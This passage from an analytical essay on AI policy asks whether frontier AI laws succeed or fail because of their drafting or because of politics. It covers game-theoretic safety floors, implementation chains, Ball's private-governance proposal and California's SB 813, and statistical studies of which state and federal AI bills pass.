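| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 on specialist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 on specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 on specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.80 on specialist | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.372 | 0 |
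| 0.50 on generalist, 1.00 on specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor on the specialist backfires here if it lies between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the generalist would lose more revenue by cutting its effort than it would save. Above 0.50, the floor requires a safer product than the market would have supplied. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor backfires for any revenue split that gives each firm a share. In an example with one generalist and three specialists, a weak floor on the specialists lowers the safety of two of the three products and the total safety of all three. They also found backfiring when they simulated nearly 50,000 games in which firms choose performance as well as safety.

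In the last row of the table, floors on both firms double the product's safety and raise both profits. The firms can't get this result with a promise alone. Once the generalist has built to 0.50, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than the 0.50 it promised, and the generalist knows this in advance. A binding rule stops the specialist from adding less than it promised. Companies that ask for regulation might therefore want a commitment they can't make privately, though Stigler would suspect them of wanting a barrier against competitors.

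These results come from a theoretical model of a market, which Laufer and colleagues don't test on real firms. The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that every firm obeys the floor, and that a specialist can make up for whatever the generalist neglected. The last assumption is doubtful for the most serious risks from frontier AI. A company that adapts an AI model for hospitals can make its own product safer, but it can't do much about somebody else using the same AI model to help design a weapon. The danger of regulating only the specialist is more obvious for those risks, even without game theory.

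The example also supports the design view less than it seems to. A weak floor on the specialist raises the generalist's profit, so a large developer would have good reason to lobby for that rule. The harm comes from the design, but the model does not explain how the regulator came to choose that design.

### How small failures add up

A sound rule can still fail in implementation. The classic study is *Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky. In 1966 a federal agency, the Economic Development Administration, promised Oakland, California, about $23 million for public works, including a marine terminal and an aircraft hangar. The projects were supposed to create about 3,000 jobs for unemployed residents. The money was available and hardly anyone opposed the goal, but three years later the agency had spent only about $3 million.

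Pressman and Wildavsky traced the decisions the program depended on and counted about 70 separate agreements among federal officials, the city, the port and employers. If each agreement succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all of them succeed is p^70, which is about 49% at p = 0.99 and about 3% at p = 0.95. A program can therefore be very likely to fail even if its participants nearly always cooperate and nobody opposes it. This counts against the view that politics decides everything, and the obvious remedy is to design programs that need fewer agreements.

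The arithmetic underestimates the chance of success, though, because it assumes that the agreements are independent and that one refusal ends the program. Elinor Bowen objected in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982) that officials can try again after a refusal, negotiate several agreements as a package, and build momentum from early successes. If every party that refuses gets a second chance, also at 95%, the chance of each agreement rises to 99.75% and the chance of all 70 to about 84%. If negotiators instead bundle the 70 into ten packages at 95% each, the chance of success is about 60%. Policy design determines how many agreements a program needs, but second attempts take time and officials will make them only if somebody still cares about the program, so persistence depends largely on politics.

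Frontier AI rules also depend on several steps going right. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. For this to work, a developer has to notice an incident, decide that it qualifies and report it, and the office needs staff who can understand the report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty depends on one definition whose scope is legally uncertain. Under the present wording, a developer could fail to report in good faith or use the uncertainty as an excuse. The paper recommends that regulators read the definition in light of the law's purpose and strengthen incentives to report voluntarily.

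### Building capacity and avoiding lock-in

If good rules are hard to write now but will be easier to write later, it may be best to prepare and wait. Winter and Bullock call their version of this approach "radical optionality". They see a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, but they are deeply uncertain about how. They argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on being able to regulate well later.

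They want reporting and transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, better security against model theft, and a permanent, well-funded CAISI. They also want governments to hire more experts than current rules require, as a reserve for emergencies. They think all this would burden developers very little. For example, they say a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months.

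The case for waiting rests on lock-in, the tendency of a regulatory regime to outlast the reasons for it. Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and favors a large role for private governance, fears that rules written now would lock in a bad regime. Legislators writing an early law have to choose what to regulate, such as models, companies or uses. Agencies and compliance departments then organize around that choice, and people whose jobs depend on it will defend it. Congress makes few laws (27 in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count), so a mistake may stand for decades. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 federal law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

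Regimes are not always so durable. Colorado replaced its 2024 act before the act took effect. The worry is more convincing for federal statutes, which are harder to change, but it applies equally to those that deregulate. Winter and Bullock opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws because Congress was unlikely to reverse or replace it.

Callander warns that the industry may become too strong to regulate while governments are still learning, which suggests that waiting is dangerous. Winter and Bullock expect instead that an obvious danger would make strong regulation politically inevitable. Kefauver's experience partly supports them, although Congress already had a drug regulator and a draft bill. If Winter and Bullock are wrong, the option they want to preserve will lose much of its value before anyone uses it.

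Their own evidence also shows that policy design does not explain every failure. They observe that nobody seems to publicly oppose more testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested expanding CAISI's role, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan has a section on building up evaluations. Yet by their account Congress has treated bills for a federal evaluation program, such as one from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, as gestures with no serious chance of passing. A shortage of ideas can hardly explain that, although these bills may have had faults that better drafting would avoid.

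### Can anyone measure good design?

To test whether design decides success, researchers need a measure of good design that doesn't depend on the result. Otherwise the claim becomes circular, since any law that succeeded would count as well designed.

A recent attempt to score AI proposals from their text shows how far off such a measure is. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) rates each document on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each attribute has a weighted checklist. The safety checklist, for example, gives testing requirements 25% of the weight and whistleblower protections 10%. Software cuts the document into overlapping 200-word passages, measures how close each passage is in meaning to each of 31 checklist items, and keeps the highest score for each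 item.

The scores show what a proposal is about, and Carvão and colleagues state that the scores don't measure effectiveness or desirability. The method can't distinguish a clause that imposes a duty from one that grants an exemption from it, so a bill that exempted every developer from safety testing might score well on testing.

To check their work, Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 experts about the categories and checklists and scored 91 model policies. Of these, 73 scored highest on the attribute the team had assigned them to, but this is a weak test because the same policies had helped to shape the checklists. The 20 policies in the safety group scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3), largely because both checklists include cybersecurity. The team then ran the method on 883 other American documents and found broadly the same patterns.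 The models again disagreed mostly over safety and national security.

None of these checks compares a law's score with what happened to the law. Several of the experts warned that a law's text gives an incomplete picture because its effects depend on funding and enforcement, and one suggested adding an enforcement item to every checklist. That item would bring the instrument closer to measuring design quality, but someone would still have to show that high-scoring laws do better.

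Without such a measure, people often call a bill badly designed only after it has failed. The Colorado sponsor, for example, made his admission about his 2024 act when the state was already replacing it. Complaints made before a bill fails are better evidence, but opponents will attack the design of almost any bill, as they did with SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it, because a drafting objection sounds more respectable than a financial one. A fairer test would have people score bills before the vote, using criteria fixed in advance, and then follow the bills through passage and enforcement.

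Leicht's criticism of compute thresholds is fairly close to a prediction of this kind, since he published it before New York enacted a threshold in the RAISE Act. The defect he described did not stop the act from passing. If he is right, the damage should appear at the enforcement stage, when a developer releases a dangerous model that falls below the threshold and does not have to report to the state.

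## The case that design and politics cannot be weighed separately

Scoring bills before the vote would still not separate design from politics, because sponsors write bills with the vote in mind. A bill may score badly because its sponsor had to change it to win votes, and a law that scores well may last because its wording won it new supporters. Explaining either result would require considering both design and politics.

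The political scientist Eric Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer take this view of American reform in general. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), they write that the question is how politicians' goals interact with the policies they inherit and the resources around them, not whether politics causes policy or the reverse. They expect no single variable to explain why reforms last.

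One of their examples is Model Cities, an urban renewal program of the 1960s. Its planners wanted to concentrate money on a dozen distressed cities to find out whether intensive help could break the cycle of poverty. To win votes, its supporters in Congress spread the money more widely, and by the time the law passed, 227 congressional districts were eligible, though the total had not grown. No district got enough to care about, so nobody fought for the program, and a few years later the government merged it into another funding stream. The need for votes spoiled the design, and the spoiled design lost the program its support, so it would be odd to assign a percentage of the failure to politics.

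### Why "which matters more" may have no answer

Suppose a proposal succeeds only if it has a coalition behind it, which happens with probability p, and contains a workable rule, which happens with probability d. If the two are independent:

Probability of success = p × d

With p = 0.2 and d = 0.5, the proposal has a 10% chance of success. Doubling either p or d raises this to 20%, so in that sense neither matters more. But adding one percentage point to p raises the chance by 0.5 points, while adding one to d raises it by only 0.2, because p is the lower of the two.

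A reformer deciding what to do next also needs to know how much work it takes to raise p or d by a point. If a month of campaigning would add one point to p and a month of drafting would add three points to d, she should spend the month drafting, since 3 × 0.2 is more than 1 × 0.5. Segerie's argument for moving people from research into advocacy is about this kind of choice. It could be right even if nobody can say how much of past failure was due to politics.

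Explaining past results is harder, because the answer depends on which proposals are in the sample, even when the same formula applies to all of them. One researcher might study newly introduced bills whose drafters copied from each other, so that d is 0.5 for all of them while p runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The chance of success would run from 5% to 45%, and she would correctly report that politics explains all of the variation. A colleague might study proposals that all have strong backing (p = 0.8) but whose rules range from hopeless (d = 0.1) to excellent (d = 0.9). He would find chances between 8% and 72% and correctly report that design explains all of the variation.

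Something like this may be happening in the debate over AI. People who follow bills through legislatures see a lot of political variation, while those who study how enacted laws are implemented see only proposals that won a majority at least once, so they will tend to notice the drafting.

### When the sponsor chooses the wording

A sponsor can trade p for d, or d for p, although the formula treats them as separate. Suppose she can set her bill's stringency, s, anywhere from 0 (demanding nothing) to 1 (demanding everything she wants). The bill passes with probability 1 − s and, if it passes, is worth s. Its expected value is then s(1 − s), which is 0.21 at s = 0.3 or s = 0.7 and peaks at 0.25 when s = 0.5.

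Now a scandal increases public support, and the probability of passage becomes 1.4 − s, with a maximum of 1. The expected value, s(1.4 − s), peaks at s = 0.7, so the sponsor writes a stricter bill. Politics alone caused this change in design. At any given level of support, extra stringency never raises the chance of passage. But the stricter bill had a 70% chance of passing, against 50% for the earlier one, so someone who compares the two texts might wrongly conclude that ambitious bills do better.

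The passage rate is misleading too, because it understates how much the politics changed. If the sponsor had kept s at 0.5, the scandal would have raised the bill's chance of passing from 50% to 90%, but she gave up half of that gain to make the bill stricter.

Sponsors may also want to pass a law regardless of what it achieves. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that Congress often writes symbolic laws, which let members show support for a popular cause without imposing the burdens of real reform. If passing any law earns the sponsor credit worth 0.4, she maximizes (s + 0.4)(1 − s) and chooses s = 0.3.

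| Situation | Stringency chosen | Chance of passage | Stringency × chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary support | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| More support after a scandal | 0.7 | 70% | 0.49 |
| Ordinary support, credit for passing anything | 0.3 | 70% | 0.21 |

A surge of support and a sponsor eager for credit produce the same passage rate here, but the surge leads to a strict law and the eager sponsor to a weak one. Three states enacted frontier AI laws between September 2025 and July 2026, but we can't tell from that count whether support had surged or sponsors wanted credit.

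The example assumes that half a rule is worth half as much as a whole one. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule could be worse than none. In that case, a sponsor who compromises to get her bill passed might do harm.

### How wording wins and loses supporters

A drafter can also use a bill's design to change its politics, most simply by covering fewer firms. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most of the state's technology companies have little direct reason to fight it. But on Olson's theory, the few firms that still have a stake can organize easily. Narrow coverage probably helps most when those firms disagree with each other or don't mind the rule much.

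A law's coverage can also widen without amendment. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover many more models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. The law could gain opponents as a result. Ball would rather define coverage by company than by model.

Phasing in a law's duties postpones the costs, which may calm the firms that will bear them, but it also postpones the benefits. Under the Social Security Act of 1935, workers would start paying a payroll tax in 1937, but retirees would not receive pensions until 1942. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how the program lost ground to a rival form of old-age assistance that paid out immediately, until Congress moved the start of pensions to 1940 and made them more generous. A long delay also gives opponents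 time to organize, and Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect.

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a law changes the politics around it, for instance by creating a group that will defend it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik followed reforms in taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other fields after they passed, and found that the lasting ones broke up the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also set an end date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had shielded them from competition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left Congress's procedures for passing tax bills as they were, and the loopholes came back.

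A law's design can lead the people it helps to oppose it. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare and charged richer retirees an extra premium of up to $800. Opponents falsely claimed that every retiree would pay the maximum. Support collapsed, even among poorer retirees who stood to gain the most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. The premium was a design choice, but the backlash also depended on opponents misrepresenting it.

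A proposal can also win over governments that have little interest in AI safety by serving goals they already have. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* (2025), published in Transformer, gives three examples:

- AI tools that reduce AI risks, such as faster vaccine development, which would appeal to a government that wants growth.
- A public body that monitors AI capabilities, which would help a government spot useful technology and foreign threats.
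- Preparation for crises such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on infrastructure, which would be expensive for any government.

Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says such proposals must genuinely serve the other goal. She also wants people to keep arguing for safety directly and to prepare blueprints for when interest returns. Her examples would mostly improve what governments know and how they respond. None would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, so there may be a limit to how much safety a drafter can get without changing anyone's priorities.

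A more ambitious design would trade one side's goal for the other's. In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht describes a "grand bargain" discussed at a 2025 conference in Berkeley. Safety advocates would get federal rules for frontier models, and people who want faster development would get preemption of the state laws they dislike. Almost everyone he met there would have put the deal into law if they could. But each side suspected the other of trying to trick it, and he thought this distrust threatened the deal. A proposal can offer something to both sides and still fail if they don't trust each other to keep to it.

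### Subsidies first, rules later

Climate policy has produced the best-developed theory about the order in which to pass laws. Many economists favor a price on carbon as the cheapest way to cut emissions, but it provokes opposition from polluting industries before it has gained many supporters. *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), by Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey and colleagues, proposes that governments subsidize clean energy first. The subsidies would create companies that profit from clean energy, and those companies would then support carbon pricing. Berkeley's summary of the work, *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015), calls this "carrots buy sticks" and reports that two-thirds of the countries and regions with carbon pricing had adopted clean-energy incentives first.

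That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it leaves out the places that subsidized clean energy and never priced carbon. If two-thirds of the places without carbon pricing also had subsidies, there would be no sign that subsidizing first made a difference. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner also warn, in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, that under this strategy the favored industries may collect too much public money and governments may lock themselves into the wrong technologies.

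The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 tested whether subsidies could win enough political support to survive. Democrats passed it without Republican votes. It offered tax incentives for clean investment worth up to an estimated $730 billion over ten years. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* reports that 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs were due to go to Republican districts, and that this was intentional. In January 2025, with Republicans in control of Congress and the White House, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) named 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal, partly because of the money flowing into their districts.

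In May the House voted 215–214 for a budget bill that cancelled or phased out most of the act, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*, so one more Republican voting no would have defeated it. The Spokesman-Review reports that 17 of the 20 districts due to gain the most from the act's manufacturing credit were represented by Republicans, all of whom backed the bill. The final law stopped short of full repeal, though The New Republic points out that it cut the parts expected to reduce emissions the most. A defender of policy feedback could say that the subsidies saved part of the act, or that three years was too short for the factories to become politically important. Still, party loyalty mostly outweighed local economic interest, even though the act was designed to produce the opposite result.

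For AI, the equivalent of a clean-energy company would be a business that profits from safety, such as a testing firm, an auditor or an insurer. A government could pay for testing now in the hope that the testing industry would later support mandatory tests. But factories and thousands of jobs gave the climate subsidies little protection, so a few auditing firms are unlikely to save an AI law from a hostile majority.

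### Ball's market in regulators

Ball's framework shows how a theory of politics can determine a design. He starts from public choice economics, which treats regulators, lobbyists and politicians as people with interests of their own. He accepts that AI companies might capture a central AI regulator, but he worries at least as much about schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies, which all stand to lose business to AI. A single regulator would give them one "chokepoint" at which to lobby for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. He thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly. He also doubts that Congress would fund a good regulator, because the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips is short of money even though the controls have often had bipartisan support.

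His alternative works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses several private bodies to set safety and security standards.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies and apply for certification. The body audits it once a year.
3. A certified developer gains protection from tort suits (civil claims for injury or loss) over harm that users cause by misusing its models. It loses the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
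4. The commission periodically reviews each private body and can revoke its license for negligence.

The commission would have no broad power to make rules, so outside lobbies would have less to gain by pressuring it. Developers would have little reason to oppose a voluntary scheme, and the protection from lawsuits would give them a reason to support it. Ball hopes competition among the private bodies would keep costs down and encourage better testing methods.

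Developers might choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that when a body loses its license, its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. If one company's model causes a disaster under lax supervision, its competitors at the same body can be sued too, so careful companies have a reason to avoid lax bodies. The threat is less convincing if every large developer uses the same body, because revoking its license would expose the whole industry at once, and the commission might not dare to do that.

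Critics can fairly say that this moves the problem of capture from a public regulator to private ones. They can point to California's SB 813, which was sponsored by Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow. The bill's first version required the state's attorney general to designate at least one private certifier. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) found several weaknesses. The attorney general had to judge a certifier's independence from the industry, but the bill set no threshold for it. Certifiers would audit their own independence, and the attorney general could not modify their plans. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were qualified to be certifiers.

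The bill also protected developers more than Ball's framework would. Certification was a defense against claims for personal injury and property damage generally, not only those caused by users' misuse, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree, both opposed the bill.

Defenders of private governance reply that good institutions can control capture. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked at those companies off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. Mueller (2026), who argues for private AI standards, concedes that industry can capture them but thinks careful institutional design and government support can manage the risk. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the legislature that writes the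 safeguards is open to the same lobbying. Ball admits that his system could become corrupt, and that preventing this often depends on culture, which clever rules can't fix.

By the summer of 2026, SB 813 was a very different bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a public commission would now write the standards for AI auditors, with seats for AI businesses, academics, workers, civil society and the attorney general. Auditors with conflicts of interest could lose their registration, and the bill no longer offered protection from lawsuits. AI safety groups now supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

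The new design may not have created the new coalition by itself, because the politics had also changed. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models, and other states and federal policymakers were showing more interest in independent evaluation. Safety groups might have backed a weaker version by then. The Senate's 31–7 vote for the bill doesn't settle the matter, because it came before the June amendments.

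### What would show this view to be wrong

The claim that "both matter" is true of almost everything, and nobody could refute it by looking at which bills pass. The position is worth arguing about only if it predicts something that the other two positions don't.

The p × d formula predicts that better drafting should help well-supported proposals a lot and poorly supported ones very little. If better drafting raises d from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of success rises by 24 percentage points when p is 0.8, but by only 3 when p is 0.1. Someone who thinks politics decides the outcome would expect a small gain in both cases, while someone who thinks design decides it would expect a large gain even where support is thin, because they think a careful text keeps opposition from forming. If researchers found about the same gain at every level of support, the formula would be wrong.

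The other prediction is about what happens after a law passes. If design changes politics, laws that passed with similar support but have different designs should face different opposition later, whereas if politics decides, what happens to them should depend on the balance of power. Patashnik and Zelizer cite some evidence for the political account. Laws that passed against more opposition are more likely to be amended later, and spending programs are more likely to end when a later Congress differs in party from the one that created them. They also repeat the criticism that scholars of policy feedback have mostly studied cases where feedback appeared. The airlines are one of those cases, and considering the Inflation Reduction Act helps correct for that bias.

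Frontier AI laws will provide a small test of whether a law's design creates groups that will defend it. Of the three state laws, only the Illinois act requires annual audits. If the view is right, auditing firms should oppose any attempt to weaken the Illinois act, and the act should survive attacks that succeed in the other two states. The view would lose some credibility if the firms did not oppose such attempts, or if their opposition made no difference.

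## Which AI bills pass: the statistical evidence

The evidence so far has mostly concerned individual bills, which can be picked to suit an argument. Since 2025 a few researchers have instead collected hundreds of AI bills and looked for what the successful ones have in common. A bill's sponsors, party support and committee should predict whether it passes if politics decides the outcome, and its text should if design does. The studies mostly point to politics, but none measures how well a bill is drafted, so they had little chance of detecting an effect of drafting.

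### How often AI bills pass

Khan, Akengin and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, analyze 1,419 AI bills introduced in all 50 states between 2017 and 2026. The volume of bills grew more than 35-fold over that time, and most never reached a floor vote. Khan and colleagues report that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate and conclude that people who want AI rules soon should look to the states.

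That multiple depends on which bills one counts. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) identifies 558 AI bills in Congress since 2015, while an earlier study by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin (2025) found 150 since 2017. Consumer Federation of America (2025) reports 219 new state laws in 2025, using a database that defines AI bills broadly. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, put the number at roughly 100.

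| Count | Bills | Enacted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States, 2025 (Computer & Communications Industry Association) | 1,134 | 131 | 11.6% |
| States, 2025 (Consumer Federation of America) | over 1,000 | 219 | about 20% |
| States, 2025 (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa) | over 1,000 | about 100 | about 10% |
| Congress, since 2015 (Le and colleagues) | 558 | 14 | 2.5% |
| Congress, 2017 to August 2025 (Khan, Rushdi and Akengin) | 150 | 3 | 2.0% |

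The share of AI bills that become law is about four to ten times higher in the states than in Congress, depending on which figures are compared. Part of this gap is unrelated to AI, because Congress passes few separate bills on any subject and often puts new rules into large packages. The National AI Initiative Act, for example, became law in 2021 as part of the annual defense bill.

These rates are even less informative about frontier AI, because they count a law that creates a study group the same as one that restricts OpenAI. The Consumer Federation of America cites Dean Ball's estimate that only a few dozen of the 1,000-plus state bills were substantive regulation. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) examined 1,804 state and federal bills in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* and found that roughly 30% focused on setting up task forces.

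Pass rates by type of bill are more informative. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026) sorts 386 state bills into three themes and reports their status on October 20, 2025. Of the 114 bills on "responsible governance", which mostly build institutions and set rules for government itself, 44 (38.6%) had passed. The pass rate was 15.5% for bills on transparency and trust, such as rules on deepfakes and chatbots, and lower still for bills to protect individuals.

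This could support either the design view or the political explanation. A bill's subject is part of its content, and the bills that require least of companies pass most often, which fits the design view. But these bills also draw the fewest opponents, and Denford and colleagues suspect that low ideological resistance is why they pass.

Excluding pending bills, which were the majority, also narrows the gap in pass rates between governance and transparency bills from 23 percentage points to about ten. Legislatures had settled only 50 of the 114 governance bills, and 44 of those (88%) had passed. About 80% of the transparency bills were pending, so roughly 78% of the settled ones had passed. Both rates overstate the bills' success, because a bill's passage is visible immediately, while a failure often becomes official only when the session ends. New York's RAISE Act was still pending on October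 20, although both chambers had passed it.

### Where bills stop

To find out where state bills fail, Khan and colleagues use a two-stage hurdle model, which treats a bill's progress as two separate tests:

1. Among all bills, estimate the probability F that a bill reaches a floor vote, given traits such as its sponsors and committee.
2. Among only the bills that reached the floor, estimate the probability E that a bill becomes law, given its traits.

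A bill's probability of enactment is the probability that it reaches the floor (F) times the probability that it then becomes law (E). Suppose that 20% of bills reach the floor whether or not they have support from both parties, and that 90% of the bipartisan ones then become law, compared with 45% of the rest. Overall, 18% of bipartisan bills and 9% of other bills would be enacted. An ordinary regression on enactment would correctly show that bipartisan bills are twice as likely to become law, but it would not show that the whole difference arises after the committee stage.

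Khan and colleagues call referral to a specialist committee the primary barrier to a floor vote, and they find that alignment between the parties decides whether a bill then becomes law. These findings appear to reflect politics, because legislative leaders usually control which committee gets a bill and members decide whether to cross party lines.

Leaders don't assign bills to committees at random. They may send the most technical and demanding bills to specialist committees, and those bills might have failed in any committee. Alignment between the parties isn't random either, because a sponsor often wins over the other party by changing the text. If a regression includes party alignment but not the changes to the text, the estimated effect of alignment will include any effect of the new wording.

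Committees that study AI and publish reports, rather than decide whether a bill may proceed, may help legislation pass. *Where U.S. State Policy and HCI (Mis)align* (2026), a paper on AI policy and human-computer interaction, cites research showing that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. However, states that already want to regulate AI are presumably also quicker to set up these committees, which could explain some of the correlation.

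*From Proposals to Enactment*, the earlier study of Congress, covers 150 AI bills. Of these, 89 stalled in committee, three passed (none of them on AI safety) and one was rejected. The study reports that 4.23% of AI bills were either passed or rejected, compared with 6.25% of all bills, and a 2026 position paper, *Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, repeats the 4.23% figure. However, the study's own counts give 2.7% (four of 150). The published percentages suggest that AI bills do only a little worse than other bills, so their main obstacle is probably the general difficulty of getting any bill through Congress.

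Khan, Rushdi and Akengin then ran a regression to see which of 12 traits predict that a bill will stall. Eight were topics, and the others were the chamber, the sponsor's party, bipartisanship and the number of sponsors. They used a ridge penalty, which shrinks the estimates toward zero to make them more stable when there are few bills. Only the number of sponsors was statistically significant (p = 0.027), and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. Each unit increase in the sponsor variable multiplies the odds of stalling by about 2.2 (coefficient 0.81).

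Khan, Rushdi and Akengin suggest that a broad coalition prolongs debate. But a longer wait may instead lead to more sponsors, because members can keep adding their names while a bill sits in committee. The result may also be due to chance. If none of the 12 traits mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 28% chance of at least one p-value of 0.027 or lower. The researchers say they corrected for multiple tests, but the standard correction for 12 tests requires a p-value below about 0.004. The reported value would meet that standard only if it already included the correction, which the other 11 p-values make unlikely. Bipartisanship had no detectable effect, but only three bills in the study passed, which is too few to contradict the finding about the states.

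Even an accurate record of where bills stop may not explain why they stop. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) describes how proposals promoted by Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, struggled in the state House. Speaker Danny Perez, also a Republican, said he would rather leave AI to federal regulators. One bill sat in committee for almost two months while the White House was urging states to hold off. A dataset would record the sponsor's party and the stall in committee, but not the pressure from Washington or any fault in the drafting.

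### Which states pass them

Denford and colleagues ask why AI bills get through in some states and not in others. They use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. A regression normally estimates what each condition contributes on average, whereas QCA allows for several different routes to the same result. It works roughly like this:

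1. Give each state a score on each condition, such as high income or a Democratic governor.
2. Group the states that share a combination of conditions, and see whether the outcome occurs in each group.
3. Remove the conditions that make no difference. If bills stall in rich Democratic states whether poverty there is high or low, poverty drops out.
4. Calculate each remaining combination's coverage, meaning how much of the outcome it accounts for.

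The six conditions are income per person, success in reducing poverty, workforce skills, the business environment, the governor's party and how the state's voters lean. Four patterns are associated with bills not passing. A weak business environment has the strongest association, followed by a workforce with few technical skills. The other two patterns are high income combined with Democratic-leaning voters, and a Democratic governor in a Republican-leaning state.

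It is surprising that bills stall in rich Democratic-leaning states, because the same team's companion study, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (2026), found that wealthier Democratic states introduce the most AI bills. The Consumer Federation of America similarly reports that California and Illinois ranked first and second for active bills, but 12th and 34th for bills signed into law.

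Denford and colleagues suggest that powerful technology companies in these states persuade legislators to slow or stop the bills, but they say this is speculation, and none of their six conditions measures lobbying. Timing may also explain why these bills had not passed. The "not passed" category includes pending bills, and California, New York and Illinois all carry bills over from the first year of a two-year session to the second, so many of these bills still had most of a year to run in October 2025. The team plans to repeat the analysis with the results of the 2026 sessions, which should help distinguish these explanations.

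A state's party leaning doesn't seem to predict very well how many laws it passes. States that Donald Trump won in 2024 passed 62% of the 219 laws that the Consumer Federation of America counts, and they make up the same share of all states (31 of 50).

The Brookings team explains some of its results by bill design. States with strong business environments had fewer failed bills, which the team attributes partly to industry experts who improve the drafting. The team also thinks highly educated states write more complex bills that then run into drafting problems. Both explanations are plausible, but the team did not measure drafting quality or complexity. Stigler would have read the business result differently, as a sign that industry gets bills it can accept.

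Six yes-or-no conditions also allow 64 combinations, more than the number of states, so many combinations describe one state or none. Rescoring a few states could therefore change the patterns.

### Popularity and cost

Le and colleagues test a theory closer to Peltzman's in an appendix to GPS-Bench, which is mainly a test of how well language models predict the effects of policies. The appendix describes an earlier pilot model of adoption. In that model, a measure passes when it addresses something the public worries about at low cost to industry, and experts' opinion of its importance matters much less.

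In the pilot, language models simulate politicians, voters, companies and other groups. Each simulated group considers re-election, party, the economy, national security and AI safety, usually giving safety little weight. It then rates a proposal from −2 to +2 and reports how important AI is to it. Another model simulates the government, weights these answers by each group's electoral power and estimates the probability that the proposal will be adopted.

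Le and colleagues tried this on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, described in neutral terms. The pilot got 37 right (77%), including 95% of the clear cases and 66% of the hard ones. It gave the same 35% chance of passing to a bill much like California's SB 1047, which failed, and a law much like Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which passed.

Language models may predict the outcomes of well-known bills by recalling them from training data. To test for this, Le and colleagues invented eight cases, and the pilot's prediction matched the intended answer in all of them. They also reversed the decisive incentive in five real cases, and the prediction changed every time. The predicted chance of a frontier licensing bill passing rose to 82% when they moved the bill to the week after a catastrophic AI attack. These results are fairly good evidence that the pilot's predictions depend on incentives, but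 much weaker evidence that legislatures' decisions do, because the theory being tested also determined which answers counted as correct.

In a second test, Le and colleagues used polls to score the public salience of 11 real measures from 0 to 1, and coded each measure's cost to industry as low, medium or high. All three measures with salience of at least 0.6 and low or medium cost passed. They were rules on election deepfakes, AI-voiced robocalls and nonconsensual AI imagery. Four of the five high-cost measures failed.

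The data don't show that salience matters, though. Predicting that a measure will pass unless its cost is high gives the right result for nine of the 11 measures. Requiring high salience as well reduces this to eight. The polls measure which issues worry people, but not whether those worries decide their votes. The data also include no separate ranking by experts, so they cannot show whether experts' priorities matter.

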